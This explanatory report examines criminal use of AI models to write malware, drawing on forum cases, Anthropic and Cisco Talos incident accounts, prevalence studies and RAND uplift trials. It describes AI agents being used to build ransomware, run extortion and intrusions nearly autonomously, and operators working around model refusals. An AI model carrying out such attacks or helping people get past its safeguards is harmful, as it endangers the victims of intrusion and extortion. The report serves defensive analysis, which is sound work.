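One forum member shared an infostealer he had made with ChatGPT. It looked for 12 common types of file, such as PDFs and Office documents, and copied them to a server. He had not secured the transfer, so other people might have been able to take the stolen files too. Another member, who called himself USDoD, posted what he described as his first script. When somebody recognised the style as OpenAI's, he confirmed that he had used its software for help. The script was a jumble of encryption functions and was harmless as posted, but Check Point thought someone could turn it into ransomware by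 fixing its faults. The last example was code that looked up current cryptocurrency prices for an illegal online market's payment system.

Check Point Research called these tools "pretty basic" but wrote that many of the criminals using ChatGPT had no programming skills at all. Its examples only partly support that second claim. The infostealer's author had shared hacking scripts before and seemed to be teaching less capable members. USDoD apparently wasn't a programmer, but he already sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies.

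Four days later, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier commented on the findings in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (Schneier on Security, 2023). He judged that ChatGPT's code "isn't that good" but that it gave less skilled hackers new capabilities. Huntress drew much the same conclusion in July 2026, when the models were far better.

By the summer of 2023, a chatbot advertised for crime, WormGPT, was on sale on HackForums, a large English-language forum, for between 500 and 5,000 euros. Its 23-year-old Portuguese programmer told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 people had paid for it. The service used GPT-J, a freely available model, and he conceded that it was no different from any other uncensored AI. He had started to block some subjects, including ransomware, but on the forums he was still promising buyers malware that most antivirus products would miss.

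In a widely reported test of WormGPT, analysts at the email security company SlashNext asked it for an email that would pressure an account manager into paying a fraudulent invoice, according to The Record's *By criminals, for criminals*. They found the email persuasive, but the test is not evidence that WormGPT could write working malware.

Later sellers reused the name "WormGPT". CyberScoop reported that a researcher at Cato Networks, a security company, had traced two of these newer products to Grok and Mixtral, ordinary models from the AI companies xAI and Mistral. Hughes and colleagues cite a study of 212 services offering AI with its restrictions removed, which found that they all depended on only eight underlying services. In their own forum data, they found very little discussion of whether such products were useful. Many people asked for free access, but that is evidence of curiosity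 more than of successful crime.

### The ransomware seller and two other cases from 2025

A case from August 2025 is better documented, because the AI company could see what the criminal had asked for. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a UK-based seller who used Claude to develop ransomware and had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, or $800 with a control panel and tools to manage infected computers. A separate product, meant to hide other programs from antivirus software, cost $1,200. The seller advertised the products to criminals while claiming they were for education and research.

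Anthropic inferred from this person's requests that they did not seem able to write the encryption, or fix problems, without Claude. A competent programmer might also ask Claude to write encryption code to save time, but someone who needs help with every fault too is more likely to lack the skill. Anthropic's analysts considered the finished ransomware capable. The case is good evidence that a person who relied heavily on AI could put ransomware on the market, though it doesn't show whether the seller could have got as far without AI. Anthropic named no buyers or victims and gave no sales figures, so the case is poor evidence about any damage that followed.

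In another case from the same publication, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and extort money. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data rather than lock the victims' files. Claude examined stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Claude also wrote some malware, but that was a small part of what it contributed.

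In the other case, a Russian-speaking developer knew Windows well but relied on Claude to write the malware. Copies appeared on VirusTotal, a public site that checks suspicious files with antivirus products, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, Ukraine and the UK. Anthropic took this as a sign that the malware might already be in use against victims. Some of the uploads could also have come from the developer or an associate testing whether antivirus products recognised it. Either way, someone had quickly turned the code from the chat into a file, which investigators can rarely show.

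### How Anthropic classified 832 banned accounts

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues classified 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts give a broader view of what malicious users do than a few striking cases can. They are only a subset of Anthropic's bans in that period, because the team needed enough detail to identify each user's techniques.

To compare the accounts, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. It numbers each technique and groups the techniques under 14 "tactics", which are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as getting into a network or taking data out. The script from the June intrusion, for example, would count as account discovery, one of the techniques for learning about a network.

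Matching the users' activity to the catalogue produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

The table gives some of the results. One account can appear in several rows.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Making files or code harder to recognise or read | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
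| Weakening a computer's defences | 55% |
| Moving from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% |

The first row represents 560 accounts and the last only 54. Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack, and far fewer used Claude to navigate a network they had already entered. The June intruder, who probably had the script ready before logging in, fits that pattern.

The 560 accounts did not necessarily produce 560 pieces of malware, or any that worked. MITRE's category is broad, and the examples Guru and colleagues give include custom scripts and tools for automating online accounts as well as more obviously malicious code. The 67% is a share of accounts banned for hacking, whose users were likely to want hacking tools, so it cannot be applied to criminals in general.

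Four in five of the users had misused Claude Code, a coding agent, so the word "chatbot" in the July headlines poorly describes what most of them used. The difference may not matter much for the danger they posed, because users who kept to the ordinary chat window had similar risk scores.

### Why the share of riskier accounts rose

Guru and colleagues calculated the risk scores, which run from 0 to 100, by adding three parts: the threat the user seemed to pose, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or possible impact. Risk formulas in security usually multiply their parts instead.

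In an invented example, each part is scored out of 10, and a user gets 8 for the threat they pose, 9 for Claude's contribution and 0 for impact because there is no known victim. Multiplying the scores gives 0, as if the user posed no risk, while adding them gives 17 out of 30. Adding made sense because Anthropic wanted to notice people who had built working malware before they used it. But a high score does not predict a successful attack, as the study acknowledges.

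The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work without needing to become more skilled. They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic got better at spotting people who were breaking into networks, it would have banned more of their accounts even if the number of such people had stayed the same.

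Anthropic may also have recorded more about each user as its detection improved. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves of the year, which is slight evidence against this. But the team chose the accounts for their detail, so the sample can't show how fast the wider population was changing. It also can't show that the number of attackers using AI grew, although the study lists that among its findings.

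Users' requests changed less than the scores did. Observations of tool-building, the category that contains malware development, fell by 12% between the two halves, and phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal logins or spread malware) fell by 8.6%. Account discovery rose by 8.9%, and automated copying of data out of networks rose by 6.2%. Guru and colleagues describe the shift as subtle, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Writing malware with AI was already routine among these users in 2025 and had become somewhat less common by early 2026, months before the press presented it as a new danger.

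The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that gap may exist because the scoring gives extra weight to such activities. A spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 is a stronger reason to pay attention to AI inside networks. The attackers connected Claude Code to openly available hacking tools and let it run them and choose many of the next steps. They broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and received the maximum score of 100. They used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, so counting techniques would not have singled them out.

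How well that campaign worked is disputed. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal suggesting that this kind of use often fails. They also note that most of the striking examples of AI-assisted hacking involve governments or government-linked groups, which have more money and expertise than the average forum member. The general trend is less disputed. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly moving beyond simple AI requests to systems in which several AI agents work on their own.

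### What forum members were talking about

Criminal forums give a different impression from Anthropic's records. Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 forum threads containing AI-related words, posted between ChatGPT's release and December 2025. They used a locally run LLM to pick out threads about vibe coding or its use in hacking, and it selected 2,603, or fewer than 3%. The researchers read the selected threads and found that about a fifth were irrelevant.

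The true share among discussions of AI is probably higher than 3%, because the search words included "model" and "prompt", which also appear in many conversations unrelated to AI. The researchers also read hundreds of randomly chosen threads, so they did not depend on this figure. In those threads, they found other uses of AI that were far more common than vibe coding. The largest effects were in trades that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results, running fake social media accounts and some kinds of romance scam.

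Both findings can be right because Anthropic looked at people it had banned for hacking, while Hughes and colleagues looked at forums where many members make their money from fraud and never write malware. They argue that programming is a fairly marginal skill in that economy because most of the work is administration, finding customers and getting paid. Forum threads also leave out people who use a coding agent without telling anybody, as careful criminals presumably would.

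### What attackers' own logs show

In August 2026, Cisco Talos described conversation logs that show in more detail how people used AI. Talos picked the cases to show the range of what it had found, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of user is. The cases illustrate how much the results varied with what the user already knew.

One person with little grasp of programming had an AI build a tool for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic from many devices until it slows or stops. But the devices that were supposed to take part did not connect properly, and the program was too large for the server. The person asked for changes in very basic terms and showed little understanding of how the tool worked.

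The model also began to object to the project after supplying the basic tool, and the operator spent a long time trying to get it to continue. Both the operator's lack of skill and the model's growing objections caused difficulties, so it is hard to tell how far the operator would have got with a more compliant model. The operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Cisco Talos thought this might be enough to start making money from attacks, but reported no attack with the tool. Across the cases, Talos found that the models' safeguards offered little protection.

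A French-speaking operator got further. Talos rated this person as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but a more capable organiser of attacks, who could manage large lists of targets and keep stolen data in order. The operator used AI to turn public research on React2Shell, a known flaw in software for building websites, into an automated system for stealing passwords and other secrets. Axios reports that the system scanned 9,180 machines and collected data from 54, or about one in 170, though a low success rate matters less when the attack is automated. The code was untidy, and some of its advertised features did not work. Talos did not have the operator's conversations with the AI in this case, and relied on the operator's instructions to it, the finished tools and their output.

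Skills other than programming sometimes mattered more. The man behind the bulk-mail campaign knew a lot about how email providers treat mass mailings, and Cisco Talos considered him an intermediate-to-advanced mail operator with much weaker development skills. He often told the AI only what he wanted and left it to choose a method, change the server and check the result. This gave him a working platform that he probably could not have built alone.

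It did not work well, though. His messages failed a standard check of the sender's identity throughout the period the logs cover, and Gmail eventually limited how many it would accept. The reports on his screen contained implausible numbers, which he noticed because he knew the business, but a user without his experience might have believed them. The AI spent much of its time repairing problems that its own earlier changes had caused.

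The most capable users built systems that needed much less supervision. Hephaestus, a toolkit that Talos also examined, could carry out an attack without human involvement, from the first survey of a target to lasting access. Its operators ran several campaigns over months and broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia. Similar toolkits have legitimate uses, because companies pay testers to attack their systems and find weaknesses. In other cases, experienced researchers used AI to find many previously unknown software flaws, which they could report to the software's makers or sell. One apparently honest researcher had more than 40 findings, each with evidence and a draft report.

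Heavy use of AI did not guarantee success. Over two long sessions, a coding assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions for a Chinese-speaking operator. It found a way to watch recordings from surveillance cameras without an account, a serious invasion of privacy that required no malware. The operator then tried to take over a server, but the assistant's repeated attempts failed. In another set of logs, an AI wrote a password-guessing program for a Portuguese-speaking security tester, who may have had permission for at least some of the work. The surviving log records about 1.9 million guesses and no successful login.

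Cisco Talos and Hughes and colleagues therefore agree, from very different kinds of evidence, that AI helps skilled users most. Whether it helped the beginner with the DDoS tool is still open to disagreement. The beginner did much worse than the experts, but may still have done better than without AI.

### An exploit for an unknown flaw

Most of the malware in these cases performed familiar functions. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case it had identified of criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Such an exploit would have been harder to obtain elsewhere than the more familiar malware.

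The flaw was in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web browser. It let an attacker who had a valid username and password get past two-factor authentication, the extra step, such as entering a code from a phone, that many services require after the password. Criminals often have those credentials already, as the June intrusion showed, and the extra step is meant to stop them. Google's analysts said prominent cybercriminals were working together and planned to use the exploit against many targets at once.

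Google Threat Intelligence Group had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. It did not believe the model was Google's own Gemini, and it cited no records from another AI company. Its evidence that AI wrote the code came from the script itself, which had many explanatory notes, detailed help menus and neat code for printing in colour. These resemble the oddities in the Huntress script. The script also contained a made-up severity score. Specialists rate known flaws on a standard scale from 0 to 10, but a flaw that nobody has reported should have no published rating. A model trained on thousands of write-ups that give a score near the start might well have copied that format.

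These signs are weaker evidence about who discovered the flaw. A criminal could have found it by hand and then asked an AI to write the script. To judge how the flaw was found, Google's analysts relied more on the kind of mistake involved. The program's author had built in an assumption about what could be trusted, which contradicted the rule that users must pass the second check. Conventional scanning tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe data handling, so they tend to miss such contradictions. An LLM can read the code more like a human reviewer and detect that it does not do what its author seems to have intended. That makes discovery by AI plausible, but a patient human reviewer could have found the mistake too.

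Even if AI did only part of the work, this case is more serious than the June script. The attacker in the Huntress case could have got much the same list of accounts with a free program, but nobody could have downloaded a ready-made tool for a flaw that was still unknown. Until the maker fixed the flaw, organisations that relied on the second login step would have had less protection than they thought. Google Threat Intelligence Group told the maker about it, and believes it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

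## How much AI-written malware is there, and does it reach victims?

AI-written malware has reached victims, but nobody has published a reliable count of it. Two security firms released figures in 2026 that seem to contradict each other. Unit 42 searched for 405 AI-linked malware samples and found only 12 on customers' devices, where all 12 set off alerts. Arctic Wolf found 22,331 files with signs of AI in about a year, and 39% of them had not been flagged by any signature-based antivirus product.

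Unit 42 and Arctic Wolf measured different things. Unit 42 checked whether particular files had turned up on devices belonging to its parent company's customers, and its result makes AI malware seem rare outside the lab. Arctic Wolf's result suggests there is a large amount that antivirus products don't detect, but the firm counted files in malware collections, whether or not anyone had used them in an attack.

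### Twelve files out of 405

Unit 42 gathered 405 file hashes from Palo Alto Networks' file-testing service, VirusTotal and published research. It then looked for files with those hashes in the company's endpoint telemetry, the records that security software sends back from the computers it protects, excluding customer accounts used only for testing. It found 12 of the 405 files, or 3%.

Most of the other 393 were demonstrations or tests. Some of the ransomware listed a payment address from Bitcoin's first block, where nobody could collect the money. Other programs' settings pointed only to the machine they ran on or to private network addresses. Companies testing their own defences had uploaded some files repeatedly, often during office hours. The rest of the 393 were AI-branded malware.

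Unit 42 concluded that about 97% of its 405 samples, all but about 12, existed only in research collections and test systems. A few more than 12 probably reached a customer in some form, because Unit 42's network records show that customers' firewalls and security software sent in between 15 and 20 of the files for analysis.

A bigger problem is that the study's endpoint records run only from December 2024 to June 2025, although Unit 42 published it on 25 August 2026. The records end a year before the intrusion that Huntress investigated. They also predate VoidLink, a large piece of malware that one developer built by directing an AI agent. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), the agent wrote more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week, and the first usable version dates from about 4 December 2025.

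Unit 42 did not say when its 405 samples first appeared. Any that first appeared after June 2025 could not have been among the 12, so including them in the 405 would make the 3% too low. Unit 42 may be right that malware authors have not yet managed to use AI to get past defences, but the endpoint records can support that conclusion only for the first half of 2025.

### What AI had to do with the twelve

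The 12 files from endpoints are as mixed as the rest of Unit 42's collection:

| Files | Malware | What AI probably did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | FunkSec, a ransomware program | Helped to write the malware |
| 3 | An infostealer called Rhadamanthys, and two files linked to the Oyster backdoor | Wrote scripts used to deliver it |
| 1 | Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app | Unclear |

Unit 42's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its list has eight FunkSec hashes, and the total comes to 12 only with all eight.

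The hashes of the three files in the middle row also appear in Symantec's *Growing Number of Threats Leveraging AI*. Symantec investigated emails that tricked people into opening an attachment, which ran a script that fetched the malware. Symantec thought an LLM had probably written the scripts, which had neat comments in very accurate English, but did not suggest that AI had written the malware. None of the scripts is among Unit 42's 12 files, so the three files that reached endpoints were the fetched malware, and there is no evidence that AI wrote it.

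One of the three is a file that posed as part of a Chinese security product. Unit 42 counted it as a separate malware family and said it included the file because it arrived alongside AI-branded bait. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* noted that the file's own behaviour did not depend on AI. Symantec had labelled the file as Oyster, a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer), so Unit 42's five families may be four.

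Recipe Lister was the most widespread of the 12, appearing at more than 50 organisations and setting off over 9,600 alerts. Unit 42 called it a "trojanized AI application" but did not explain what made the recipe-finding app an AI application. Trend Micro's *EvilAI Operators Use AI-Generated Code and Fake Apps for Far-Reaching Attacks* places an app of that name in a larger campaign and lists the same company among the campaign's digital signers. Trend Micro believes the attackers used LLMs to write clean-looking code, but its example is a different app, JustAskJacky. AI may well have written Recipe Lister too, though neither firm published evidence from the app's code.

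That leaves eight files in which AI probably wrote some of the malware itself, all from one gang. Unit 42 did not say how many of the 405 were AI-written, so dividing eight by 405 would not give a success rate for AI-written malware.

### FunkSec's victims

FunkSec became known as an AI-assisted ransomware gang in January 2025. It had claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware group that month, according to Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025). Its ransom demands were unusually low, sometimes $10,000. Check Point thought an inexperienced developer in Algeria wrote the ransomware.

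The evidence that AI helped is better than in the Huntress case. Comments in the gang's code were in perfect English, while its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The gang also credited AI in some of its own messages and released a chatbot for criminal use. Kaspersky's *Inside FunkSec* (2025) added other signs, including unused functions and the comment "placeholder for actual check". But the gang itself put AI's contribution at only about 20% of its operations.

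Researchers disagreed about how good FunkSec's malware was. Kaspersky described its design as sophisticated and was impressed that one file could both steal and encrypt data. Zezula (2025) reported in *Decrypted* that the samples mostly failed to work. Some depended on downloading a picture for the victim's desktop background. Check Point Research found that the program often repeated itself, with five separate calls to the routine that encrypts folders. A program can have ambitious features and still be unreliable, but Zezula's finding matters more for counting victims.

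The victim numbers came from the gang's own website, and the gang had an incentive to exaggerate them. Check Point Research found that some of the data the gang published came from older leaks by political hackers. The Record named several types of business on the gang's victim list, including a travel booking company, and reported that none had publicly confirmed an attack.

The timing also weakens the link between the victims and the AI-assisted program. Zezula counted 113 victims on the gang's site between 4 December 2024 and 15 March 2025, but the first known copy of the finished ransomware reached VirusTotal only on 31 December. Zezula assumes that the gang at first only stole data and threatened to publish it, and added encryption later. If so, most of the December victims who made FunkSec famous were not attacked with its ransomware.

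Some people did lose access to their files. Researchers at the antivirus company Avast built a free tool to unlock the files, and the company worked with law enforcement to help victims before releasing the tool to everyone in July 2025. Zezula did not say how many people it helped. FunkSec is good evidence that partly AI-written ransomware has harmed people, but the 113 names don't establish how many.

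Unit 42 took the gang's speed as a sign of AI, because the developer compiled the variants within six days. This is weak evidence, since a programmer fixing a faulty program may compile it several times in an afternoon. Check Point also published the eight hashes on 10 January 2025, so any security company could have blocked those exact files from then on. Unit 42 did not say when its customers encountered them.

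### A list of known files can't find a new one

Unit 42's search could find only files that were already on its list, so its results don't show whether other AI-written malware reached victims.

The script in the July warning would not have been on such a list. Paganini wrote that it did not come from any public collection or known hacking toolkit, and Huntress called the attacker's tooling "one off and AI built". Even if somebody added the script's hash later, the search would miss any other version.

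FunkSec's program was easy to look up because the gang advertised it and researchers collected copies. Unit 42's method is much less suited to finding a private script that an attacker runs on one network, so the 12 files are a minimum. The study can't establish whether the true number of AI-linked files on those endpoints was close to 12 or in the many thousands.

### What Arctic Wolf's 22,331 files were

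Arctic Wolf searched several malware collections for code with traits typical of LLM output. It didn't need a list of known files, so it could find programs that nobody had described before. But its findings are less certain, because it published no error rate for its search rules.

A rule that detected emoji in batch files, which are lists of Windows commands, produced 30% of all matches, the most of any rule. Another 18% came from a rule for Python programs that seemed to be LLM-written and were packaged to run on computers without Python.

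The collection contains real malware. Arctic Wolf's analysts traced six generations of NyxStealer, an infostealer that its makers sell to other criminals. Some programs in the collection used messaging accounts that were still live when Arctic Wolf gathered the files. More than half of the files that the analysts read by hand had names beginning with "deepseek", which suggests that someone had saved them straight from the chatbot. But the firm's list of 14 malware families also includes a tool for testing security products and a group of programs that could not run.

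The monthly figures do not show AI-written malware increasing over the year. Arctic Wolf recorded 155 submissions in February 2025 and 1,441 in March, and it linked the jump to the release of DeepSeek's R1 model on 20 January. It published no figures from before February, so it is hard to tell whether submissions really jumped or February was only partly counted. After March, the numbers went up and down. Arctic Wolf's monthly figures add up to 11,204 submissions from March to August 2025 and 10,547 in the next six months.

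A number in the tens of thousands is not large for a malware count. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports that the company detected half a million malicious files a day. At that rate, it would detect 22,331 files in little more than an hour. This comparison does not show that AI-written malware is a tiny share of the total, because the firms drew on different collections and Arctic Wolf could recognise only files with visible signs of AI.

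### Files that no antivirus product flagged

The 39% that no signature-based product recognised comes to about 8,700 files. Arctic Wolf took this as a sign that much of this malware was structurally new or actively avoiding detection. Some of the files may also have gone unrecognised because they were harmless.

A harmless file could match an emoji rule. For example, someone might use a chatbot to write a script that deletes temporary files and greets the user with a rocket emoji, and a colleague might upload it to a public site to have it checked. No antivirus product would flag the script, because it is harmless. Arctic Wolf did not publish how many of the 8,700 files its analysts had confirmed as malicious, or how many had matched only an emoji rule.

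Roughly 3,600 of the files (16%) were each flagged by at least 40 antivirus products, so they were very likely malicious. The remaining 45% were flagged by between one and 39 products. A file flagged by only one product might be a false alarm or a new threat that the others could not yet detect.

Results also depend on when a file is checked, because antivirus companies add new signatures all the time. Arctic Wolf recorded its results when it collected each file. Both firms' results can be true of the same program, as one of the FunkSec files shows. When the gang advertised version 1.5, it boasted that only three antivirus products on VirusTotal detected it, and Check Point Research confirmed this. That file is also one of the 12 that set off alerts on the endpoints in Unit 42's study. Unit 42's endpoint software can respond to a program's behavior as well as its code, and the file may have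 reached those endpoints days or weeks later.

Arctic Wolf could connect only 1.4% of the files, or a little over 300, to targeted attacks, known hacking groups or established criminal operations. It attributed the overwhelming majority to "unknown or lower-skill actors", a category that may include skilled people it could not identify.

### Arctic Wolf's laboratory tests

Arctic Wolf also ran a subset of the files on isolated computers to test whether its own products would detect them. Its main endpoint product blocked "the majority" before they could run. Other products raised alerts when the remaining programs tried to steal browser passwords, set themselves to run again later or contact their operators.

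These tests are evidence that at least some of the collection was working malware. They are too vague to measure protection, because Arctic Wolf did not say how many files it tested, how it chose them or how many got through. "The majority" could mean 51% or 99%. The firm also did not report comparing its products with other companies' or testing them on harmless scripts to check for false alarms. Laboratory tests also cannot show whether any of the files had reached a victim.

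### A year of customers' cases

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* covers a later period than Unit 42's endpoint records and starts from actual incidents. Sophos, a security company, monitors customers' systems and responds to intrusions. Between 2 July 2025 and 29 June 2026, it tagged 86 of its cases as involving AI, but on review it confirmed only 34. In 25 of the others, a developer's legitimate AI tool had set off an alarm, and the remaining 27 just happened to contain an AI-related word.

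Analysts added four cases from their own investigations, bringing the total to 38. In 35 of these, the attackers had exploited AI products or their names, mostly with fake installers. They used Claude's name in 26 cases. Only three cases involved attackers using AI themselves.

In one of the three, an attacker used the coding tool Cursor to work on ways to avoid detection. Another was a ransomware attack with scripts that looked AI-written. The ransomware encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim could not read the demand. Sophos said this might mean that AI had generated the program on the spot, but called its evidence circumstantial.

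The remaining case is the clearest published example of AI-written malware in a victim's network. An attacker broke into a financial services organisation and installed a custom program for controlling its computers remotely. Sophos found the source code in a public repository, whose change history showed contributions from both a human and an account named "claude". The program infected a device that Sophos was not monitoring. When it reached one that Sophos did monitor, the security software flagged it.

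All three were among the four cases that analysts had added by hand, so the tagging system had not identified any attacker who used AI. Sophos probably missed others, because an intrusion with an AI-written script may look like any other unless somebody reads the code. The analysis does not give the total number of cases Sophos handled that year, so the three cannot be expressed as a percentage.

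### Kaspersky's figures and the August headlines

Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026), published on 24 August, reported that AI was playing a larger part in malware development. It then gave large figures, including 5.7 million attacks in South Africa, that a reader could easily take for counts of attacks with AI-written malware.

The article repeats, almost word for word, a press release that Kaspersky (2026) issued on 30 July. The numbers come from the company's security products in the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa in the first half of 2026, and cover online threats of every kind. The 5.7 million figure is the number of attacks from online sources that Kaspersky stopped in South Africa. According to the release, the five countries where the highest share of users encountered web-based threats ranged from Türkiye, at 22.8%, to South Africa, at 17.2%. None of these figures separates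 AI-written malware from other threats.

Kaspersky gave two examples of attackers using AI to write malware. One was FunkSec, whose last known victim dated from March 2025. The other was RevengeHotels, a 2025 campaign in which attackers used LLMs to write parts of the code that infected computers and downloaded more malware. These two older cases cannot show how common the practice was in 2026.

Kaspersky (2026) reported in May that it had detected more than 92,000 attacks between January and early May in which malware or other unwanted software posed as an AI service. Fake ChatGPT apps made up 49% of them, and fake Claude and Gemini apps 18% each. Like most of Sophos's cases, these attacks show that AI brands are useful as bait. Kaspersky did not say that AI had written the software.

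### The missing percentage

None of these studies gives the share of all attacks that use AI-written malware. To measure it, researchers would need a representative sample of attacks, the malicious code from each one, and a reliable way to tell whether AI wrote that code, and they rarely have all three.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026) reproduces figures from the publisher Cybersecurity Ventures in which LLM-assisted malware grows from 2% of detections in 2021 to a projected 50% in 2025. The 2% would mean about 1.7 million LLM-assisted detections in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, which is very hard to believe.

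The published counts support narrower conclusions:

| Source | What it counted | Period | What the count can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Known AI-linked files found on customers' endpoints: 12 of 405 | December 2024 to June 2025 | Few of these particular files reached these customers |
| Arctic Wolf | Files in malware collections that matched rules for signs of AI: 22,331 | February 2025 to February 2026 | Many files in the collections looked AI-written |
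| Sophos | Customer cases involving AI: 38, of which three had attackers using it | July 2025 to June 2026 | AI-written malware reached at least one victim, and most of the AI cases Sophos recognised involved fake or compromised AI products |
| Kaspersky, July release | Online attacks of all kinds, including 5.7 million in South Africa | January to June 2026 | Nothing about how common AI-written malware is |
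| Kaspersky, May release | Attacks disguised as AI services: more than 92,000 | January to early May 2026 | Criminals often use AI brands as bait |

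## Does AI lower the skill needed to make malware?

Even a perfect count of AI-written malware would not show whether AI has made malware easier to write, because skilled programmers might have written all of it. Long before the July warning, officials were saying that AI reduced the skill needed. In *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, published in January 2024, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced an assessment that AI was lowering the barrier to entry for novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause).

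Criminal cases are poor evidence because they do not show what the same person would have managed without AI. Without Claude, the ransomware seller of August 2025 might have given up, hired a programmer or adapted someone else's ransomware.

Cases also don't show how often attempts succeed, because someone who asks a chatbot for malware and fails will probably never appear in a security firm's publication.

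### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with AI than similar people do without it. In a study of biology tasks, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had an LLM with novices who had only the internet. The comparison group matters because real beginners already have search engines, tutorials and tools written by other people, so comparing chatbot users with beginners who had no help would exaggerate the uplift.

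The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign volunteers to use AI or to join a control group that works without it. If volunteers could choose, the most experienced programmers might all pick AI, and their experience would look like an effect of the AI. Random assignment spreads experience, patience and talent roughly evenly between the groups, so a large difference in the results probably comes from the AI.

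Nobody can run such a trial on real criminals attacking real companies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) proposes estimating AI's effect on real attacks indirectly. The method starts with an estimate of the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, then adjusts it using AI models' test scores and security experts' judgements. This covers attacks that no laboratory could stage, but the result is only as accurate as the experts' guesses.

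### RAND's trial with 157 people

RAND, an American nonprofit research institution, ran a randomised trial of hacking tasks for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI wanted to know how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of them could use AI models that were among the best of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

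The participants worked on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which people break into a system set up for the purpose and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text. The tasks involved operating inside networks, exploiting weaknesses in operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. These tasks formed three "attack chains", each a series of questions that led to a complete attack.

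RAND found no clear overall benefit from AI. Its estimates of uplift for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, meaning that differences of that size could easily arise from the luck of who ended up in which group. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The easiest chain gave some hint of a benefit, and the hint was stronger for novices than for technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity:

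| Effect of having AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who completed the easiest chain | Up 18 percentage points | Up 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

A gain of 18 percentage points would be large if it held up, but a trial of this size leaves room for doubt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 16 of 40 novices with AI finished the chain, compared with 9 of 40 without it. The gap is 17.5 points, but the usual calculation of uncertainty for groups that small gives a range from about 2 points in favour of the people without AI to about 37 points in favour of those with it. That result would be consistent with AI helping a great deal or not at all.

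Aguirre and colleagues therefore say there is "limited" evidence that novices gain more, and that the differences in speed were not significant. The speed data also cover only the people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, they were probably slow, and including them would make the AI group look slower than it should.

Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains, so the measured uplift on them is close to zero regardless of how much the AI helped along the way. The trial is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not turn ordinary people into capable attackers within the time allowed, but much weaker evidence that they were no help.

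Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and suggest that AI gave people some basic knowledge and the motivation to keep going. They advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. If they are right, AI's main effect on beginners in 2025 was to keep more of them working on problems they would once have abandoned.

The models' refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. The trial therefore measured the uplift from commercial products with their safeguards on, and a model that never refused might have helped more.

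### The same challenges, given to an agent

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and reached a different conclusion in a follow-up on 25 June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers repeated the same challenges with the coding agent Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the models cost less than $20 in total to use.

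Some of these challenges had been too hard for nearly all the human participants, who had up to eight hours and, in half the cases, a chatbot. The researchers gave Claude Code simple instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and stepped in only occasionally, when a process got stuck. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now carry out complex hacking tasks that novices, and even fairly technical users, could not have done a year earlier.

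The later study used newer models and gave them a different job. In the trial, a chatbot advised a person, who needed some skill to understand the advice, type the commands, notice what went wrong and describe it accurately. Claude Code ran the commands and read the results itself.

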